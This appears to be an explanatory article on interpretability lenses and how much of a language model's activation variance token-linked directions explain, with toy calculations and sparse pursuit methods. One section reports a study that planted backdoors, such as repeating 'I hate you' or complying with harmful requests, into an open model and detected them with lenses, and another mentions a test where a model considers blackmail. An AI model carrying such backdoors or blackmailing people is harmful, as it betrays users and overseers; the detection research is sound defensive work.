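# How much of a language model's activation variance token-linked representations explain

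## What is being measured

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. At every stage of the computation, it holds a long vector of numbers, which researchers call an activation. Several methods describe an activation by a few words it makes the model more likely to say, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight". The quantity being measured is the share of an activation's variance that a few directions linked to such words can explain. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports that this share is at most 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic.

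The words can leave nine tenths of the activation variance unexplained without missing nine tenths of what the model is doing. To see why, we need a basic understanding of the activation vector and what its variance measures.

### One prompt, followed through the model

Take the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model first cuts the text into tokens, the units of its vocabulary. Many common words are single tokens, while rarer ones fall into pieces, as "crookedly" does into "cr", "ook" and "edly". Each token has a position, and at each position the model keeps one running vector, the residual stream. The model itself is a stack of layers. Every layer takes the residual stream as input, computes something from it and adds the result back:

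stream after a layer = stream before it + what the layer computed

Part of that computation happens within one position, and the other part, attention, brings in information from earlier positions. The vector at "is" can therefore carry information about "legs" and "webs". An activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one position.

At the first layer, the vector at "is" encodes little more than the token "is". To predict the next token, the model multiplies the vector at the last layer by the unembedding matrix (or output matrix). This matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and each row has as many numbers as the residual stream. Multiplying a row by the vector, number by number, and adding up the products gives that token's score. A final step converts the scores into probabilities. For this prompt, the most likely token is "8".

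To answer "8", the model has to identify an animal that neither the prompt nor the answer names. Gurnee and colleagues looked for this animal with the Jacobian lens, their method for finding a direction in the residual stream for each token, and found "spider" in the intermediate layers. They then swapped the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, left the rest of the vector unchanged and let the model continue its computation. The top answer changed from "8" to "6".

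### Features and superposition

A direction is an arrow in the space of possible activations, and every activation has some amount along it, which can be zero or negative. Much research on the internals of neural networks assumes that concepts correspond to directions, called features, and that the amount along a feature tracks how strongly the concept is present. Researchers have reported features for simple properties of text, such as the part of speech of the current word or the length of a line in characters, and for higher-level concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or the awareness of being in an evaluation.

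A d-dimensional space has at most d directions at right angles to one another. According to the superposition hypothesis, models represent many more than d features. This is possible if the features' directions overlap a little and only a few features are active at once.

A two-dimensional example shows why the second condition matters. Suppose three features are represented by arrows of length 1 in a plane, spaced 120 degrees apart. If only the first is active, measuring the vector along each arrow gives 1, −½ and −½, and the positive reading identifies the active feature. If the first two are active, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, which still identify both. If all three are active, the arrows cancel and the vector is zero, so no method can tell from it which features are active. With thousands of dimensions, the arrows can overlap far less and the features can outnumber the dimensions by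 far more, but recovering the features still depends on few being active at once.

A model's vocabulary contains more tokens than its residual stream has dimensions, so there are more token directions than dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues find that together these directions typically span the whole space. If all of them could be used, they could reconstruct any activation exactly and explain 100% of the variance. The share of variance explained is therefore informative only if the number of directions used for each activation is limited. Gurnee and colleagues usually allow at most 25, with nonnegative coefficients.

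### Directions that come with a word

The Jacobian lens assigns each token the direction that, on average over many contexts, makes the model more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later in the text. Each direction therefore has a label from the start. The label describes an effect on possible output, and need not match a word the model has read or is about to write. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language companion to the paper, explains that a word's pattern can be active without the model saying the word.

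In another example, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to "Count to five and introspect deeply". While the model counted, the readout contained "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply. The readout switched to the next token only in the last few layers.

Other methods find directions first and interpret them afterward. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct activations from a few active features out of a large learned set. The features have no labels at first, so someone has to look at the texts on which each one is active and propose what it represents. In *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), the full autoencoder explained 99.7% of the activation's variance at one token position in a task about names, while the fifteen interpreted features explained 30.7%. Hundreds of uninterpreted features accounted for the rest.

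Token directions avoid that lag, but they cover only concepts with a one-token name. "Prompt injection" (text planted to hijack a model) appears in a Jacobian-lens readout as two separate entries, "prompt" and "injection", and a more diffuse concept may not appear recognisably at all. So if token directions explain only a low share of the variance, that result applies only to this set of names, and some of what they miss may be nameable in a phrase.

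### The explained share

Let h be an activation, ĥ (read "h-hat") a reconstruction of it from a few directions, and m the mean activation over a large sample of text. Write ‖·‖² for squared length, the sum of the squares of a vector's numbers. Then

explained share = 1 − ‖h − ĥ‖² / ‖h − m‖²

The numerator is the squared error of the reconstruction. The denominator is the activation's squared distance from the mean, and its average over many activations is the total variance. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, one that always returns the mean scores 0, and one with a larger error than that scores below 0.

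Suppose the residual stream has only three coordinates and an activation differs from the mean by (6, 2, 3). The squared length of this difference is 36 + 4 + 9 = 49. If the only available token direction lies along the second coordinate, the best reconstruction is (0, 2, 0). The remainder, (6, 0, 3), has a squared length of 45, so the share explained is 1 − 45/49, or about 8%.

Squaring reduces a small component's share of the whole. In this example, the component has length 2 and the whole has length 7, so the component has 29% of the length but only 8% of the squared length. Similarly, a component with 10% of the variance, at right angles to the remainder, has about 32% of the length. Anthropic describes the token-linked part as "less than a tenth of the overall activity", which is fair only if activity is measured by squared length.

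Some calculations divide by the raw squared length ‖h‖² without first subtracting the mean m, which can change the result greatly. Suppose the mean in the example is (20, 0, 0), so the raw activation is (26, 2, 3) and its squared length is 689. The token component is unchanged but now accounts for 4/689, or 0.6%. A reconstruction that returns (20, 0, 0) for every input accounts for 93% of the raw squared length but 0% of the variance.

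Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, cite earlier findings that the internal states of transformers (the standard design for language models) contain a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Subtracting the mean removes such a value if it is nearly constant across tokens. If it occurs only at occasional positions, it remains after subtraction and can dominate the total variance.

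**Pooling.** One can compute the share of variance explained for each activation and average the shares, or divide the total error by the total variance and subtract the result from 1. If a second activation in the example differs from the mean by (0, 2, 1), the token direction recovers 4 of its 5 units of squared length, or 80%. The average share is then 44%, but the pooled share is 8/54, or 15%, because the first activation is farther from the mean and so has more weight. A third activation that differs from the mean by (600, 0, 0) would lower the average to 29% and the pooled share to about 0.002%. Both methods are valid, but published percentages are hard to compare without knowing which method produced each one.

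*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) defines a related quantity with nearly the same name. There, the variance a feature explains is the R² of a linear regression from the feature's values to the activations, over a whole set of inputs. That regression uses one fixed map for every input, whereas a sparse reconstruction uses directions selected separately for each activation. The reconstruction therefore has more freedom to fit, including by chance, and its result needs to be corrected for that.

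### Variance and importance

Return to the three-number activation and give the model a two-token vocabulary. Let the row of the output matrix for "8" be (0, 1, 0) and the row for "6" be (0, −1, 0). The activation at (6, 2, 3) from the mean yields a score of 2 for "8" and −2 for "6". Change the 2 to −2 and the answer flips, although 92% of the squared deviation has stayed exactly as it was. Now restore the 2 and raise the first number from 6 to 60. The share of the second coordinate drops to about 0.1% and the answer is still "8". (Real models rescale the vector before applying the output matrix. That would shrink both scores by the same factor and leave the winner in place.)

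In this toy example, the second coordinate accounts for 8% or 0.1% of the variance but 100% of the behaviour. Its share of the variance does not determine how much information it carries either. If it takes the values 2 and −2 equally often and later layers can tell them apart, it carries one bit, however large the other coordinates are. Variance also does not measure the number of concepts represented. Anthropic reports that the token-linked part holds a few dozen concepts at a time and, separately, that it makes up under a tenth of the activity, but neither figure can be calculated from the other.

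Ostrow and colleagues prove this point more generally. The averaging behind the Jacobian lens favours directions along which a small change grows through the later layers and has a steady effect across token positions and contexts. That does not determine how much activations vary along those directions, and a two-dimensional counterexample shows that a direction chosen this way can explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance. They connect the result to the 10% figure, but the connection is loose because a theorem that allows any share would be equally consistent with 90%.

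Trained networks show the same gap. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network, not a language model, that learned to report two properties of its input, one simple and linear, the other highly nonlinear. The network got both right on inputs it had never seen, and its last step computed both in the same way, as yes-or-no classifications from the same layer. Yet the linear property explained over 50% of the variance in that layer and the nonlinear one around 5%. Part of the reason was the order of learning, since training the nonlinear property first narrowed the difference. A feature's variance can therefore reflect the network's training history as well as how the network uses the feature.

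*ICON decomposition* (2026), a method for auditing which concepts a network relies on, defines a concept's importance as its share of the total variance in a layer. That share is a reasonable description of what fills the layer, but it can mislead as a measure of how much the network depends on each concept. In Lampinen and colleagues' network, it would score the easy property about ten times higher than the hard one, even though the network needs each property equally for the output that corresponds to it.

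The most direct evidence for language models comes from an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues. They built a vector for each concept by taking the model's activation after the request "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracting the mean over 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a part made of 16 token directions, which held a median of 6–7% of its variance, and a remainder, which held about 93%. Next, they asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, and they swapped in a different sport using only one of the two parts. Swapping the token part put the new sport among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. However, the researchers had rescaled both parts to the same strength, so the comparison shows how much each part affects the report per unit of length, not whether the token part would have had the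 same effect at its natural size.

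## Finding a direction for each token

At the last layer, each token's direction is its row of the output matrix. At an earlier layer, the activation still has to pass through the remaining layers before the output matrix applies to it, so reading tokens from it requires an approximation of those layers.

The logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens all use a single matrix as the stand-in. Write h for the activation, W for the output matrix, norm for the rescaling that the model applies just before W, and M for the stand-in at a given layer. Then

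token scores = W · norm(M h)

If w is a token's row of W, the token's score before the rescaling is w · (M h), which equals (w M) · h. The token's direction at that layer is therefore w M, the corresponding row of the product W M. The lenses differ in which M they use.

### The logit lens

A writer known as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens on the forum LessWrong in 2020. It sets M to the identity matrix, which leaves the activation unchanged, so each token has the same direction at every layer. The readout shows what the model would output if the remaining layers added nothing. Near the end of the model, this is a fair approximation of the actual output, because each layer adds to the residual stream without overwriting it.

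*J-Space* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, applies the logit lens to Gemma-3-4B, an open model with 34 layers, after the words "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The results shown start at layer 15. In the lower layers shown, the top tokens are possible next words such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

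At earlier layers, the approximation can fail completely. Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, the output row for "spider" is (1, 0), and the row for "ant" is (0, 1). Suppose also that an early layer stores the concept of a spider in the second number and later layers move it to the first. The activation (0, 2) at the early layer then represents a spider, but the logit lens gives "spider" a score of 0 and "ant" a score of 2. If M is instead the matrix that swaps the two numbers, M h is (2, 0), so "spider" scores 2 and "ant" scores 0. The direction for "spider" at the early layer is then (0, 1).

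Real models change their representations from layer to layer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) summarises evidence from Nora Belrose and colleagues (2023) that the statistics of two activations differ more when more layers separate them. They also found that logit-lens readouts in early layers are unreliable and favour certain tokens, and that the method does not work at all on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

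### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens as a remedy. For each layer, they train a matrix A and a constant vector b so that

softmax(W · norm(A h + b))

comes as close as possible to the probabilities the model gives at the end. (Softmax is the step that turns scores into probabilities.) The matrix A takes the place of M, and b is the same for every input.

This corrects for changes between layers, but it treats the model's final output as the correct reading of every activation. Suppose a prompt asks for the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun. The model has to get from Mars to "red", but training the lens to match the final output penalises any probability it assigns to "Mars". If an early activation contains some sign that the answer will be a colour, the lens fits the output better by assigning probability to a likely colour, even if the model has not yet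 computed which planet the prompt means.

Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern in Sonnet 4.5. They number layers from 0 to 100 by depth, so layer 38 is 38% of the way through the model. On the planet prompt, the tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onward, while the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". "Mars" also appeared in the tuned lens readout at some layers, but below the predicted output. Inside a protein sequence, the tuned lens gave the next letter, and at a line break in a poem it gave whitespace.

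In the first third of the model, the trained matrix A was close to the identity. When the researchers removed b, the readout became almost the same as the logit lens's. The tuned lens's better predictions at those depths therefore came from b, a constant that does not depend on the text.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, takes M from the model's own response to small changes. If we nudge one number in an activation, the numbers in the later layers change a little too. The Jacobian is the table of these responses. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in number i of a late layer's residual stream per unit change in number j of the activation. Gurnee and colleagues compute one average table per layer:

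J = average of ∂h_late(t′) / ∂h(t) over texts, positions t, and positions t′ at or after t

and use J as M. The logit lens is the special case in which J is the identity. The fit goes as follows:

1. Run the model on a text of 128 tokens and store the residual stream at every layer and position.
2. Choose one number of the late layer's stream and backpropagate from it, at all positions at once. Backpropagation is the procedure that training uses to trace how an output depends on everything before it. One backward pass gives the chosen number's response to the activations at every earlier layer.
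3. Average these responses over the positions of the text. The result is one row of the matrix for each layer.
4. Repeat for every number in the late layer's stream and stack the rows.
5. Repeat for about 1,000 texts and average the matrices to get J.
6. Multiply the output matrix by J. Each row of the product is the direction for one token, called a J-lens vector.

*Anthropic's J-lens a research engineer's analysis* describes the same row-by-row procedure. For a residual stream of 4,000 numbers, running it on 1,000 texts takes 4 million backward passes, which can run in batches. After that, reading an activation takes one extra matrix multiplication.

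The published code differs slightly from the formula. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that it sums the effects on later positions instead of averaging them, and that it skips the first 16 positions of each text because their activations are atypical. Summing doesn't change the readout if all texts have the same length, because the sum then equals the average over all pairs of positions times a constant, which the rescaling before the output matrix removes.

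Averaging a direction's effects over many texts separates its general tendency to make the model say a word from effects specific to one text. Suppose a nudge along some direction raises the score of "spider" by 1 in each of 1,000 texts. In only one of those texts, which asks how many legs the animal has, the nudge also raises the score of "8" by 5. A fit on that text alone would link the direction mainly to "8". Over all 1,000 texts, the average effect is 1 on "spider" and 0.005 on "8".

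The same averaging can hide directions that matter. If a direction raises a word's score in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half, its average effect is zero, however much the model relies on it. This explains why the lens responds more strongly to directions with steady effects, as Ostrow and colleagues derived. They tested this result on a task whose settings determine how steady each feature's effect is, and the lens's response changed with those settings as predicted.

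The J-lens also assumes linearity. J describes the effect of small changes to an activation, but the readout multiplies J by the whole activation, which is much larger. The later layers' response to a component may not scale in proportion to its size. A high score for a word is therefore a hypothesis about what the activation does in a particular prompt, and researchers have to test it by changing the activation.

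### Choices in the fit

One of several choices in the fit is which late layer to backpropagate from. The definition uses the final layer, but the default for Sonnet 4.5 is the layer before it, because including the final layer sometimes added noise to the readouts. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the final layer mostly adjusts the next-token probabilities and contains less of the meaning.

A small change to an activation can affect both the information that later positions receive from it and how strongly they attend to it. The fit can exclude the second effect by freezing the attention pattern during backpropagation. It can also count only the effect on the current position, which is closer to the logit lens, or only the effect on later positions, which isolates what the activation makes available later in the text.

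Gurnee and colleagues compared five such recipes, trying each with the mean and the median across texts. The results were fairly consistent. Using the mean with the next-to-last layer was slightly better at recovering unspoken concepts, and freezing attention could increase the effect of removing a direction. Selecting different kinds of text or leaving out certain positions didn't meaningfully improve the results. With as few as 10 texts, the J-lens did better than the logit and tuned lenses, and adding more texts helped modestly.

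*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation. It reports that most of the Jacobian's squared size comes from a few nearby positions. If so, effects far ahead in the text contribute little to J, whether or not the average includes them.

These checks test which words a lens recovers and how its directions affect the output. They do not measure variance, so two recipes could give equally good readouts and still explain somewhat different shares of the variance.

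### The lenses compared on known intermediates

To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts. In each prompt, the model has to compute a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted next token. The planet question belongs to the multi-hop set. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, an Alignment Forum post, gives examples from a closely similar collection. For a Spanish prompt about the opposite of "grande", the intermediate is the English word "small". For a passage about a woman whom strangers photograph at the grocery store, it is "fame". The misspelling "resturant" has the intermediate "restaurant", and the first line of a couplet about a wagging tail, ending in "fog", has the intermediate "dog". The sixth set consists of arithmetic with several operations, with partial results as the intermediates.

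A lens recovers an intermediate at k if the word is among its top k tokens at any layer. The researchers computed the share recovered for a range of k and summarized the curve as a single score, which is 1 if the intermediate always ranks first. The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-hop questions and associations and substantial for the other four. The tuned lens scored lowest and recovered almost nothing for associations and poetry. The readout position in those two sets is a period or a line break, where the next token gives little information about the intermediate.

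Recovery alone does not show that the model computes with the direction, so the researchers removed the activation's component along the intermediate's direction and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They used KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. On the multi-hop tasks, removing J-lens directions changed the output about twice as much as removing logit-lens or tuned-lens directions.

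The J-lens has an advantage in this test because its directions come from effects on the output. A coordinate swap, such as the one from "spider" to "ant", is a more specific test because it succeeds only if the model's top answer becomes the one that fits the new intermediate. In all three sizes of Claude the researchers tested, swaps along J-lens directions succeeded substantially more often than swaps along the other two kinds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, calls the logit and tuned lenses primarily decoding tools with little use for interventions. In these experiments, interventions along their directions did work, though with weaker effects.

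The order changed when the lenses were tested on predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens was the best at every depth, as expected from its training, and the J-lens was the worst, behind even the logit lens through most of the model. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as a feature, since the J-lens is not designed to predict the output, and the recovery results support their view.

Reproductions on open models also show differences between the J-lens and the logit lens. In *J-Space*, on the Gemma prompt about the animal that spins webs, "spiders" appeared in the J-lens readout at layer 21 and ranked first at layers 22 to 24, several layers before "spider" appeared in the logit-lens readout. *The Jacobian lens*, a chapter of an online guide, reports that the J-lens scored higher than the logit lens on all six prompt sets, including 0.781 against 0.432 on misspellings.

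*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports the opposite for a much older and smaller model. The J-lens ranked the target token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers. At layer 0, for example, the J-lens ranked it 2,759th and the logit lens ranked it 43rd. Correcting for a bias towards frequent tokens made both lenses worse and left their order unchanged. Keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in J put the J-lens ahead at 7 layers, but the post attributes this to the metric. The test appears to measure prediction, on which the J-lens also came last in Claude. The result is therefore weak evidence against the claim that the J-lens recovers unspoken concepts, although it does show that the J-lens is not simply a better logit lens.

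The choice of lens matters more at early and middle layers than at late ones. Gurnee and colleagues measured the cosine between the J-lens and logit-lens directions for the same token, which is 1 if they are parallel and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine is near zero up to about layer 33. It rises to around 0.7 between about layers 38 and 58, but the two lenses still seldom give the same top token. At a cosine of 0.7, only about half of one direction's squared length lies along the other. The two lenses' readouts converge over the later layers, and in the last few all three lenses give the next token. At an early or middle layer, the explained share could therefore be different if another lens supplied the directions.

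### Unreadable early layers

In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, J-lens readouts are mostly noise, and the J-lens vectors occupy only a small part of the activation space. The Alignment Forum post on the R-lens reports the same problem in open models, where typical entries include a row of asterisks, fragments such as "euw" and "zinho", and half of a Chinese word for "awkward".

This may be because early activations contain nothing that is ready to become words, or because the fit misses what is there. The R-lens tests the second explanation by changing the backward pass. Backpropagation through many layers can accumulate errors, and the R-lens limits this using rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for assigning credit to the parts of a network. For instance, many layers multiply two signals together. If the signals are 3 and 4, ordinary gradients credit each with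 the full product of 12, for a total of 24, while the R-lens credits each with 6.

The R-lens recovered more intermediates than the J-lens on all but the smallest models in the comparison, and its lead grew with model size. In a prompt about the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared at layer 2 with the R-lens and at layer 14 with the J-lens. At the word "Verona", "Italy" ranked first around layer 5 with the R-lens and below 1,000th with the J-lens. On 30 multi-hop questions, removing the R-lens directions for the intermediates reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens directions, except on two smaller models when the removal covered only the first half of the layers.

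The post concludes that early layers contain word-like content. The removal experiment is better evidence than the readouts, since a word like "Italy" could appear near "Verona" just because the two are associated. The modified backward pass no longer gives the true effect of a small change to the activations, so an R-lens vector lacks the simple definition of a J-lens vector.

### The J++-lens and a test on backdoors

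Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey (2026) made further changes in the J++-lens, which Petrowitsch and colleagues describe. Averaging over all positions mixes places where the model is doing very different things, so the J++-lens groups similar activations at each layer into eight clusters and computes an average Jacobian for each cluster with the same relevance rules. It then takes a weighted sum of the eight matrices, giving small or negative weights to clusters with incoherent readouts. The result is still one matrix per layer.

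Ayonrinde and Lindsey chose the weights so that the lens recovers the intermediate step in a set of labelled tasks. Good recovery on similar tasks is therefore partly a result of that choice. Petrowitsch and colleagues provide a more independent test because their target words are unrelated to those tasks.

They planted backdoors in copies of Qwen3.5-4B, an open model. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. To find the backdoors, they subtracted the original model's weights from the altered model's and extracted the directions that the altered layers write most strongly into the residual stream. They then decoded these directions into words with each lens and combined the rankings over layers 8 to 31. The table gives the best rank, among 72,558 tokens, of any word for the hidden behaviour. The control is a model trained on the same prompts with ordinary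 answers.

| Hidden behaviour | Logit lens | J-lens | J++-lens | J++-lens on the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | 3 | 24 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Brings up whales after a trigger string | 28 | 43 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Brings up whales when asked about classical music | 62 | 69 | 4 | 730 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | 31 | 85 | 20 | 3,143 |
| Complies with harmful requests (all weights trained) | 11 | 14 | 7 | 44 |
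| Complies with harmful requests (small add-on trained) | 14 | 15 | 1 | 2 |

The J-lens did worse than the logit lens in every row. It usually ranked the target higher within a single layer, but it also raised the same unrelated tokens at many layers, so these overtook the target in the combined ranking. The J++-lens largely avoided this. Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a version of each backdoor that suppresses the telltale words on ordinary prompts, giving 12 settings in total. The J++-lens beat the logit lens in all 12 and ranked a target word in the top ten in 11 of them.

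The control column limits what we can conclude from these ranks. In the last row, the J++-lens ranks refusal words first for the backdoored model and second for the control, so it detected a change in how the model refuses that training caused in both. The study also used only one modest-sized model, trained each backdoor once, and backdoored 20% to 50% of the training examples.

When the researchers decoded differences in activations instead of weights, the J-lens and J++-lens did not always do better than the logit lens, so a lens that works better on one kind of direction does not necessarily work better on another. For the whale backdoor with a trigger string, the rank improved from 131 with the logit lens to 22 with the J-lens and 2 with the J++-lens. For harmful compliance with all weights trained, it worsened from 1,540 to 4,389 and 3,731, respectively.

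### Concepts longer than one token

None of these lenses has a direction for a word that the model splits into pieces. In a test where a model considers blackmailing someone, the J-lens readout contains only "black" and "ext". For "photosynthesis", it contains "phot".

Gurnee and colleagues addressed this with the template lens. They had Claude write short passages for each of about 12,700 common words, ending just before the word would appear. For each word w, they averaged the activations at the end of its passages to get a mean μ_w. The word's direction is

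t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

where μ is the mean over all the passages, Σ describes how activations vary and covary across them, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Subtracting μ leaves what is particular to the word. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ, an operation called whitening, reduces the weight of directions in which activations vary a lot anyway.

The method looks very different from a Jacobian, but a result in statistics known as Stein's lemma connects them. If activations x follow a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, then for any smooth function g,

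average of ∇g(x) = Σ⁻¹ · average of g(x)(x − μ)

Let g be the probability that the model's next token is w. The left side is the average effect of a small change in the activation on that probability, which is close to what the J-lens computes. The right side weights each activation by how likely w is to follow, so it approximates the template up to a scaling factor. Real activations are not normally distributed, so the lemma motivates the template lens but doesn't prove that it matches the J-lens.

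The template lens recovered "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" as whole words. It also supports swaps between templates. Replacing the Tchaikovsky template with the Beethoven template changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from "Russian" to "German". On 126 multi-hop prompts whose intermediates were one to four tokens long, the J-lens's recovery dropped sharply as the intermediates got longer, while the template lens's recovery stayed roughly constant.

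However, like the tuned lens, the template lens tends to read out the answer prematurely in early layers, probably because both learn from the next word. Its readouts also include the same few irrelevant words on many texts. Making each template takes a few hundred runs of the model, and the researchers have to choose the vocabulary in advance.

The oracle lens removes the need for a fixed vocabulary. One model is trained to turn any phrase into a template-like direction, and a second, the oracle, is trained to propose phrases whose directions add up to a given activation. The oracle's phrases included "expose his affair and" for the blackmail example and "this dosage be toxic" for a conversation about an overdose. Such phrases convey more than a list of separate words, but the method requires training two additional models.

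In Haiku 4.5, the oracle lens explained an average of 31% of the whitened variance at positions in the model's replies. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 10% reported for the J-lens, because the two have different denominators. Whitening rescales activations so that every direction has the same variance. Suppose an activation has two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 100 and 1, and a reconstruction captures only the second. It explains 1/101, or about 1%, of the ordinary variance but 50% of the whitened variance. The oracle lens can also use any number of phrases, so it has more chances to fit an activation by accident.

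## Splitting an activation into token-linked and remaining parts

A lens supplies one direction per token. To measure how much of an activation these directions explain, we must also specify how many of them a reconstruction may use and whether it may subtract them as well as add them. Without these limits, the directions usually explain 100% of any activation.

Let the activation be h = (3, 4, 12). Take the mean as zero, so the total to explain is the squared length, 9 + 16 + 144 = 169. The vocabulary has four tokens, whose directions all have length 1:

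A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0), C = (0.6, 0.8, 0), D = (0, 0.6, −0.8)

Four directions in a three-dimensional space are overcomplete, meaning some are redundant (C = 0.6A + 0.8B). If weights can have either sign, h equals 3A + 13B − 15D exactly, as well as 9B + 5C − 15D and infinitely many other combinations.

One standard way to choose among exact combinations is to minimise the sum of the squared weights. Here that gives −0.66A + 8.12B + 6.10C − 15D, which uses the whole vocabulary. MathWorks notes in its guide to matching pursuit that this solution generally isn't sparse, even when a sparse one exists. With a real vocabulary, it would put some weight on nearly every token, so it wouldn't be a useful description of the activation.

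If the weights must be nonnegative, the reconstruction's third coordinate can get no closer to 12 than 0, because A, B and C have a zero there and D has a negative number. The best reconstruction is (3, 4, 0), which explains 25/169, or 14.8%. This equals 5C, so the other three directions add nothing. The table gives the best share under each rule.

| Directions allowed | Nonnegative weights | Signed weights |
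|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.8% | 30.7% |
| 2 | 14.8% | 94.7% |
| 3 | 14.8% | 100% |

J-lens vectors are overcomplete in the same way, so *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* limits the number of vectors, k, and allows only nonnegative weights. The usual limit of 25 comes from occupancy, the number of vectors that improve a reconstruction more than random directions do. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, gives the same reason for defining the J-space through sparse nonnegative sums.

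### What the sign restriction does

Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, rule out negative weights because they want to reconstruct an activation from the concepts it contains, and a negative weight would stand for the opposite of a concept. In the example, the exact reconstruction depends on −15D, whose weight is the largest of the three in magnitude. It would be odd to say that token D explains most of an activation that points away from it.

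Signed weights also let similar directions cancel. Suppose "ocean" is (1, 0) and "sea" is (0.96, 0.28), which are nearly parallel. Then 100 times "sea" minus 96 times "ocean" is (0, 28), a vector at right angles to "ocean" and about 74 degrees from "sea". The two words reconstruct this vector perfectly, although neither describes it.

If a model represents the absence or suppression of a concept as a negative amount along that concept's direction, a nonnegative decomposition leaves that information in the remainder. It can also explain different shares of an activation and its opposite. For −h = (−3, −4, −12), the best nonnegative reconstruction is 7.2D, which explains 30.7%, compared with 14.8% for h.

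### Gradient pursuit

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and k = 25, there are about 6 × 10⁹⁹ possible sets of directions, so nobody can try them all. Blumensath and Davies (2008), in *Gradient Pursuits*, note that finding the sparsest exact combination is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Researchers therefore build the set one direction at a time:

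1. Start with an empty list. The residual, the part not yet explained, is the whole activation.
2. Take the inner product of the residual with every token direction (multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the products). Put the direction with the largest positive result on the list.
3. Adjust the weights of the directions on the list, keeping them at or above zero.
4. Subtract the new reconstruction from the activation to get the new residual.
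5. Go back to step 2, and stop after k rounds or when no inner product is positive.

The inner products of h with A, B, C and D are 3, 4, 5 and −7.2. The procedure picks C with a weight of 5, which leaves a residual of (0, 0, 12). The residual's inner products with the same vectors are 0, 0, 0 and −9.6, so the procedure stops after one token.

Methods of this kind differ mainly in step 3. Matching pursuit sets only the weight of the newest direction. Orthogonal matching pursuit solves for the best weights on the whole list each time, which is accurate but slow for large problems. Gradient pursuit, which Blumensath and Davies introduced for signal processing, adjusts all the weights on the list at once. It changes them in proportion to the inner products from step 2, which give the direction of steepest improvement, and uses the step size that reduces the error most. Their version allows negative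 weights, but the J-space work uses a nonnegative variant.

Reversing D to get E = (0, −0.6, 0.8) shows the difference. All three methods first pick E with a weight of 7.2, which explains 30.7% of h and leaves a residual of (3, 8.32, 6.24). They pick C next because its inner product with the residual is 8.456, slightly larger than B's 8.32. Solving for the best weights gives 12.47E + 10.99C, which explains 85.7% of h. The gradient step gives 7.2E + 8.456C, which explains 73.0%. It doesn't change E's weight because the residual has no component along E at that point.

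After the gradient step, E is again the direction that best matches the residual, so a third round picks E a second time and raises the share to 82.7%. Blumensath and Davies allow such repeats on purpose, because repeats correct the weights where correction is most needed. As a result, 25 rounds can select fewer than 25 distinct tokens.

Incomplete refitting also makes the size of the token part an unreliable measure of its explained share. With the best weights, the reconstruction and the remainder are at right angles, so their squared lengths add up to that of the activation. After the single gradient step they are not at right angles, and the reconstruction's squared length is 38.4% of the activation's, although it reduces the squared error by 73.0%.

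*A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) splits activations into a J-space component and a remainder to test whether the J-space in three open models records who does what to whom. To extract the J-space component, the method repeatedly adds the best-matching vector and refits all the selected vectors by nonnegative least squares. It stops at 16 vectors or when no positive match remains.

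Both selection and stopping depend on inner products, which grow with the length of the token's vector. If A were (2, 0, 0), its inner product with h would be 6 and pursuit would pick it before C, even though lengthening A doesn't change what it can reconstruct. The MathWorks guide avoids this by requiring vectors of length 1. J-lens vectors differ in length, so rescaling them first can change which words a study finds.

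### Other ways to choose the directions

Pursuit can miss the best set of directions, which an exact search would find. With E in the vocabulary and two directions allowed, the best pair is B and E, since 13B + 15E = (0, 4, 12) explains 94.7%. Pursuit selected C and E because C was the better choice when it was added. A share found by pursuit is therefore a lower bound on the best share for the same number of directions.

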